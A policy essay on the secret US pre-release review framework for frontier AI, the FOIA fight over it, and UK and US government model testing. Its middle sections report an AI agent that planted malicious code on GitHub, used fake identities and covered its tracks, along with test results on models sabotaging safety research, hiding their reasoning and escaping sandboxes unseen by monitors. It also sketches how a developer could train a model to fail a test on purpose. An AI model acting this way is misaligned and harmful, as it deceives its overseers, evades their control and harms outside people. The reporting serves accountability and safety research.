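President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office and has generally resisted regulating the technology. He changed course after models appeared that could find serious software flaws and exploit them at scale without human help. Mondaq names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. Such a model can help defenders repair their systems or attackers break in, so it matters who gets it first. By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

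Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The order lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not mention other dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

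Officials also had 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order does not say what happens if the reviewers find something alarming.

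The government's access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers need some protection because a government copy of an unreleased model is another copy that someone could steal. But the same rules could stop officials from telling anyone what they found. The order leaves it to the framework to settle whether a test result belongs to the company or the government.

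Section 3 ends by saying that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, but this does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control office sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit over the framework, says that nobody had used that export power to control access to an AI model before. Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to partners that government agencies had designated. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, according to Fortune (2026).

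A developer considering declining a voluntary review therefore knows that the government has other ways to stop a release. A person familiar with the talks said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### A document that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Many observers expected to see the framework because the order classifies the tests but not the framework itself. But the official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported.

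The next day White House staff went through the document with invited companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, and Axios reported on 9 September that the companies were essentially relying on memory. Semafor reported that officials also told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

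Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously after the meeting. The order and a list of documents that the government later produced in court are firmer evidence, but they reveal less.

| Question | What official documents establish | What unnamed people told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber skills, as the NSA director decides | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without a clear definition of either; open models are excluded |
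| When does the government get a model? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do | When it is close to release; officials do not want early versions |
| Who reviews it? | Several agencies have a role, and the NSA director decides whether it is covered | Officials from various offices, using secure storage and detailed access logs |
| Who else gets it early? | Partners that the government has cleared, with messages about them dating from 25 June | No names, and no answer on whether foreign governments qualify |
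| Must companies report incidents publicly? | The order does not mention it | The framework has no process for it |

The two descriptions of covered models may both be right, since the framework could define them in general terms and leave the numbers to a classified document. But one person told Axios that, under the definition, the government in effect assumes companies know when they are making a new frontier model. This would be a strange basis for a security programme, though companies may find it workable while only a few of them build such models.

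Another reported term could matter more for safety. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of powerful models before release, which poses a risk that many earlier proposals did not address. But the word could also mean government employees, and the rule would then mainly protect the company's property. Anyone with access to the framework's text could probably tell quickly which group is meant.

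### The request for the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies under FOIA for the framework and for information on who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework and told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

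Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would force the agencies to hurry. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so several rounds of reviews would be over before an ordinary lawsuit finished. Congress also had to decide soon whether to extend legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. The June order had created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which seems to depend on those protections, but the White House had not said who had joined it or on what terms.

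*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government answered quickly with 132 pages, which were almost completely blacked out. They revealed very little except that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that secret rules known only to powerful officials and companies were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

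On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the documents naming trusted partners, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

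The refusal, which covered all four agencies, came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and said they could not release any part of them.

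The framework takes up seven of those pages, in a Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another seven pages are a 24 May draft of the June order, and include a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. No record in the index is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

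The government sent the messages about trusted partners between 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, and 17 September. So officials were already deciding who could have early access to a covered model while they were still writing the rules, a fact the government had not announced.

No court seems to have ruled on the refusal by early December 2026.

### The legal grounds for withholding everything

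The government withheld the framework itself under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Exemption 1, for classified information, is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later, as the rules allow. The government had already shown the text to company staff. It is not publicly known whether those staff had security clearances. If they did not, the government would find it harder to argue that the document was properly classified.

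According to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording is close to the "exceptionally grave" damage required for Top Secret, but it doesn't exactly match the standard for any classification level. The mismatch may just be careless drafting, but a judge would still want to know which level applies and who chose it.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law encourages companies to report threats to the government by protecting the information they share. It could well cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it is less obvious why it would cover rules that officials wrote for a review programme.

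The letter bases its Exemption 5 claim on the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The draft order is a strong candidate for withholding because it contains lawyers' views from before a decision. The case for withholding the framework is weaker if it is final, as the White House said in August. Hammond also argues that the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege. The draft order is the only record the government produced on the legal authority for the two programmes, so if the exemption holds, the public will have no official explanation of what law allows them.

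Even if parts of the framework deserve protection, others presumably repeat terms the White House published in the June order, such as the 30-day limit. FOIA's rule on separable passages should require the government to release those passages, since it is hard to see how doing so could harm anyone.

The messages about trusted partners fit the theory of mutual shielding more closely. The government withheld them under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, and says the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Customer lists are a standard example of commercial information, which the *Argus Leader* ruling made easier to withhold. But the messages also record officials' decisions about who may use a powerful model before everyone else. If officials favoured a well-connected firm or overlooked a hospital network that badly needed the model, the companies'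 commercial secrecy would help hide it.

There is also a good security reason to withhold the names, because thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking to work out where to steal it. That risk should fall sharply once the model is on general sale, so the government could publish the names after each release. It could also say now how many partners there are, what industries they belong to and how it chooses them.

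### Who gains from private rules

On 9 September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually campaigns for more. They say the government must disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", and that Congress needs these details as it considers its own rules for frontier AI. They accept that the government may need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.

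The signatories worry about different things, and without the framework's text, neither side can show that the other is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that the rules may be too weak to protect anyone, and wrote on X that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

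Protect Democracy argues more broadly in its complaint that nobody can check rules they don't know. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, a court cannot review an action that nobody can identify, and a company that the government leaves out has no way of knowing why. The complaint also contrasts the framework's secrecy with the disclosures made after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups it had invited to investigate published their own analysis. The public learned far more about a private company's embarrassing failure than about the government's rules for preventing another. Other developers still do not know whether the government's reviews test for that kind of failure.

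The coalition's letter also argues that secrecy favours the largest companies. Those companies commented on the draft and attended the briefing, so they can plan a release around the review. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the meeting would have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what they were agreeing to. Customers might also prefer models they think the government has approved. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in its analysis of the June order that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard if most of the industry joins. It added that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the classified threshold.

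Early access may give an even larger advantage. If a bank or software firm can use the best model weeks before its competitors, it can repair its systems and build products while they wait. Two people from smaller technology businesses gave statements supporting Protect Democracy's request for an injunction. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) is from the founder of a company that makes AI software for litigation, and *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026) is from a partner in a studio that creates start-ups.

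Some of the framework's reported terms weaken this argument. The reviews mainly burden the leading companies, which may have to wait up to 30 days before giving a new model to partners. Companies with less advanced models will probably not be covered at all. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also seem to be exempt, which could help them catch up. But some of them fear that the exemption will push cautious customers towards closed models that have been reviewed.

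The large companies clearly gain from knowing the rules, but it is uncertain whether they gain from the programme as a whole. Publishing the framework would remove the advantage of knowing the rules, with almost no drawbacks. It would do less about early access, because the government and the developers would still choose who gets it.

### Secret test questions and secret rules

The June order does not require the White House to publish the framework. The White House has offered little explanation for withholding it beyond the official's remark in August and the legal grounds in the October letter. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. The best arguments for secrecy therefore have to be inferred, and they are much stronger for the tests than for the framework.

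A benchmark is only useful if developers have not prepared their models for its particular questions. Suppose the NSA asks a model to break into 50 simulated networks and sets the threshold at 20 successes. A developer that had the 50 networks could train its model on them, and the score would no longer be a good measure of how the model handles unfamiliar networks. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could instead train the model to fail on those networks while keeping its skills everywhere else. Developers might also accidentally include published test questions in their training data.

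Publishing cyber tests can also be dangerous. Tests that use real, unpatched flaws would give attackers a list of targets. Questions based on intelligence work could reveal which methods the NSA knows about, and detailed results would show a foreign government which models are worth stealing.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. If it were public, a developer could stop just below it, and adversaries would learn what level of skill worries the US government. But a developer that cannot see the threshold does not know when to ask for a review. As a compromise, the order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers when appropriate. This is reasonable as long as someone independent can check that the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

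None of these reasons applies to most of the rules. School examiners keep the questions secret but publish the syllabus, the exam date and how to appeal. A government could similarly publish who decides whether a model is covered, how long a review can last, what officials may do if a model looks dangerous, and whether the developer may release it anyway. This information would not help anyone train a model to pass. Protect Democracy made the same distinction when it left the tests and the threshold out of its request.

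The government may have good reason to keep a few of the rules secret. Revealing where it stores unreleased models would help a thief, and officials may reasonably want to revise a new procedure before publishing it. Companies might also share more in confidence, especially about weaknesses they have not yet fixed. These are reasons to redact some paragraphs or delay publication, but they do not justify withholding all seven pages, particularly from companies that the government wants to participate voluntarily.

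Whether the rules are public would matter most after a failure. If a reviewed model later helped criminals shut down a hospital, the developer could say it had followed the framework, and the government could say it had carried out the review. Without seeing the rules, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had missed something, the developer had ignored a warning, or the framework had never required anyone to look. Publishing the rules would not answer all of this, because the test results might stay secret, but it would show what each side had promised to do.

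Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led framework. Nolan quotes her as saying that oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". A narrower proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would strengthen the existing order by adding independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

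## Government testing of models in the United States and Britain

Two public bodies were testing frontier models before the White House wrote its framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. Its name was extended in autumn 2026 to include "Super Intelligence", so recent sources call it CAISSI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both depend on the companies' consent because they cannot force a company to hand over a model, they cannot buy a model that its developer has not released, and released models come with safeguards that hide what the models could do without them.

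### What the companies agreed to

CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It was then the US AI Safety Institute, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. It has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

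CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, which houses the centre. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can ask questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking.

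The announcement says that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". It does not say whether a company may object to a result being published, or what happens if a model performs badly. Officials were not blocking releases, though the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) predicted that their reviews would influence how and when models are released. The June order's 30-day review and classified benchmarks came later and are a separate programme.

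AISI also works by agreement with developers, who let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 2025 the British government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February), OpenAI (July) and Google DeepMind (December). They cover much more than testing. Anthropic's is largely about using AI in public services, OpenAI's mentions possible investment in British computing infrastructure, and Google DeepMind's covers scientific research. AISI appears in them as a research partner. The government therefore tests these companies' models while also wanting them as investors and suppliers, which gives ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel even if AISI's researchers would risk one.

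### Why a tester might keep quiet

A company benefits from a government test because experts may find flaws before attackers do, and customers may trust a tested model more. But it also risks a damaging report. Suppose the test has a benefit of 3 to the company and a published bad result would do it a harm of 10. The company should invite the tester only if it thinks the chance of a published bad result is below 30%. If the harm would be twice as great, the limit falls to 15%. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to want discretion about the findings that the public most needs to hear about.

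The limit rises if refusing a test also hurts the company. In the original example, if customers or governments are suspicious of untested models and refusing would leave the company 4 worse off, it should accept up to a 70% chance of a bad report. A tester with a strong reputation can therefore be more outspoken than a little-known one without companies refusing its tests.

Discretion can also give testers deeper access. A developer that trusts a tester can provide an unfinished model, remove its safeguards, and explain how its filters work, any of which would help a rival or an attacker if it leaked. An outspoken tester may get only the access any customer has. A discreet tester can report a flaw in time for the developer to fix it, so some secrecy makes models safer. But outsiders have trouble telling this apart from secrecy that only spares the company embarrassment.

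Private evaluators face the same choice. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust this review, but a company with a veto can block a damaging review entirely, including any statement about redactions. METR expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

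### The incident that AISI disclosed

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into and retrieve protected data from. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The models had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

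They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI shut down every run within about an hour of the alert.

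AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often a model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

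AISI published all this on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and took part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and thought it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets.

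The report embarrassed AISI and two companies whose cooperation it needs, so it is good evidence against mutual shielding. But some of the story would probably have come out anyway, because the malicious code was on a public website, a maintainer had dealt with the fake accounts, and GitHub needed to know. The report also appeared when such news was common. Nolan reported that week that Meta had just become the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. Still, AISI could have said much less. It named both models and described actions that outsiders might never have connected with a government laboratory.

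The partnership survived, and AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examined what the behaviour revealed about Anthropic's model. AISI (2026) said it wanted to know how far the model's own failures had contributed to the incident, in addition to the weak security around it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the technical part of that work, in which the researchers reran the task in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, which probably made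 the report easier for Anthropic to accept but is also more worrying than a fault in one product.

### What AISI publishes about named models

AISI regularly publishes test results for named models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research when playing a research assistant at an AI company.

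In a later round, AISI found no model that began sabotage unprompted. It also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Customers can use such figures to compare versions of the same product, which they could not do if told only that a government had tested them.

AISI's most recent findings raise doubts about such tests, including its own. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which AISI published on 2 December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model reliably acts as intended. If a model nearly always considers that it might be in a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary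 use.

The figure is easy to overread, because a model could consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting any differently. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for a narrower set of cases, in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema credits the company for measuring this but complains that it hardly estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An overseer would need that estimate to know how much to discount a good result.

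The technical report behind the December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, covers how easily a monitor can catch a model doing something wrong. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three of its experiments:

- Researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems worth about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model can work out without writing.
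- They told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it does not show how often models hide things unasked.
- They asked models to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

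The sandbox figure leaves out the 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs in which it refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The version tested also had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

The newest model AISI tested in that experiment escaped unnoticed in 32% of attempts. AISI identified it only by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose who made it. Developers have an obvious interest in keeping an unreleased product secret, and anonymity may have been a condition of testing the model or publishing the result. The public learns how fast the technology is changing, but no journalist or customer can ask the developer what it plans to do about the escapes. The secrecy does little harm if AISI identifies the model once it is on sale.

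### CAISI's silence and the White House

CAISI has also published results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly reported on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so an agreement with a developer does not necessarily rule out publication. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI did not need the company's consent, and criticism of a Chinese rival was unlikely to draw objections in Washington.

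In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Since August, Britain's AISI has published findings on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but CAISI seems to have published nothing about any of them.

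Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, also told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it as acting director. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

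In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office later signed the letter refusing to release the framework for reviewing models.

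CAISI always answered to a politically appointed secretary, so the change moves it from one part of the administration to another, but it could make CAISI's work harder to see. CAISI's results are among the easier records about frontier models to obtain, because Exemption 4 does not easily cover the government's own tests. If staff send those results to the president's advisers, officials may claim the results are confidential presidential communications, as they did for the framework. Informal reporting may also leave fewer records to request.

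The evidence suggests that the government is more responsible than the companies for CAISI's silence, even though CAISI needs the companies' consent. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working with AISI after it named their models in an embarrassing report. The American government can also put far more pressure on a developer than Britain can, as Anthropic learned from the export controls in June, so CAISI should have less to fear than AISI from offending one. None of this is proof, because companies may also press for silence in private, and results from classified tests may have to stay secret whatever either side wants.

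### Who gets to test first

The US government has also affected which models AISI can test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to American organisations only. It was the first of the company's releases that AISI did not receive. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company as saying that it was working with the US government to expand access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not mention the missing model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

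American policy explains later events better than retaliation by Anthropic does, although Anthropic had a possible motive to punish AISI, whose incident report had appeared four weeks earlier. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a claim by Politico's sources that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, so the policy must have allowed British tests in at least some cases. By December AISI had also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so its exclusion from Anthropic's new models did not last.

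A US official can defend this order of testing because the companies are American, and a model that is very good at hacking is a security risk wherever a copy of it goes. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports British fears that only Washington would review frontier models. Britain's AISI, which publishes its results, would then depend on permission from the US government, whose own testing body has stopped publishing. A developer that could cite an American request as a reason to give AISI nothing would not need to ask AISI to keep its findings confidential.

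### Whether a test has changed a release

To show that a test changed a release, someone would need the test result, the version of the model tested, and the version released. The tester and the developer have all three, but outsiders usually have only the released model, and they cannot switch off its safeguards to repeat the test.

AISI's sabotage tests offer a hint that its work influenced Anthropic's models. In earlier rounds, models frequently refused to help with safety research, which could slow that research down. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. Anthropic may have acted on AISI's findings, but it could also have noticed the problem itself or removed it by accident while training for something else.

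OpenAI gave a more direct account in September 2025, when it said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is how cooperation should work, and publishing the flaws early would have helped attackers. But this account came from the company, which has no similar reason to announce a warning it ignored. NIST mentions product improvements without giving an example.

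Outsiders have only dates from which to judge what happened with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's safety report on the model was public by 12 November, and AISI's December report came at least 20 days later. AISI had tested a pre-release version, but that does not show whether Anthropic knew about the 96% or 45% figures when it decided to release the model, or whether AISI advised it to wait. A dated list of the tester's recommendations and the developer's reply to each, with technical details removed, would answer most of these questions. Neither government seems to publish such a list.

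## The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Testing a model before release can also uncover dangers unrelated to the model's behavior. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain the attacks. Shared secrecy is easier to justify here than for contracts or review rules, because a full account could help someone read other people's messages or forge their signatures, and no single company can fix the problem.

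### What the companies and governments said

The two companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

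Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that there was no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The algorithms in those standards rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

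The government had already mentioned the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA advised operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's advice as calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA joined the national cyber director's office and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

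Both descriptions can be true. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has a good enough attack. Even if nobody can read the messages today, anything in them that must stay secret for ten years is already at risk.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use, but he would not name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse said questions about the secrecy were "for NSA". His confirmation makes it much less likely that the companies were exaggerating. But the centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's own code-breaking agency,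 so it is not a very independent judge of whether the details should stay secret.

### What outsiders have worked out

In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several algorithms that it has not approved for their systems. The agency does not say that anyone has broken them, and it suggests that larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Websites use these curves to agree on encryption keys and prove their identity. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one of them, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers may call an algorithm broken even when the attack on it is impractical. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company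 Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

A Reuters report of 6 December, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The agency was reportedly also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work in this field and a "first look" at significant findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

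On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

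### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the people who can fix it before they tell the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. They publish the details once a repair is available or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives the product's maker 90 days. Without a deadline, a company may put off an expensive repair indefinitely, and its customers cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about.

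A weakness in the mathematics takes longer to fix than this timetable allows. Banks, phone makers, websites and hospitals all have to replace the affected algorithm, which is sometimes built into hardware that is hard to update. Before the December warning, US agencies had until 2035 to complete the change, with earlier dates for their most important systems. Publishing a practical attack after 90 days would therefore be reckless.

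But secrecy becomes less useful with time, because others may make the same discovery. For example, if a hostile government had a 10% chance of finding the weakness each month, the chance that it had found it would be about 47% after six months, 72% after a year and 92% after two. Two companies found weaknesses separately within "recent months", which suggests that rediscovery could be quick. The companies themselves cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. If so, a long pause in research could hurt defenders more than attackers.

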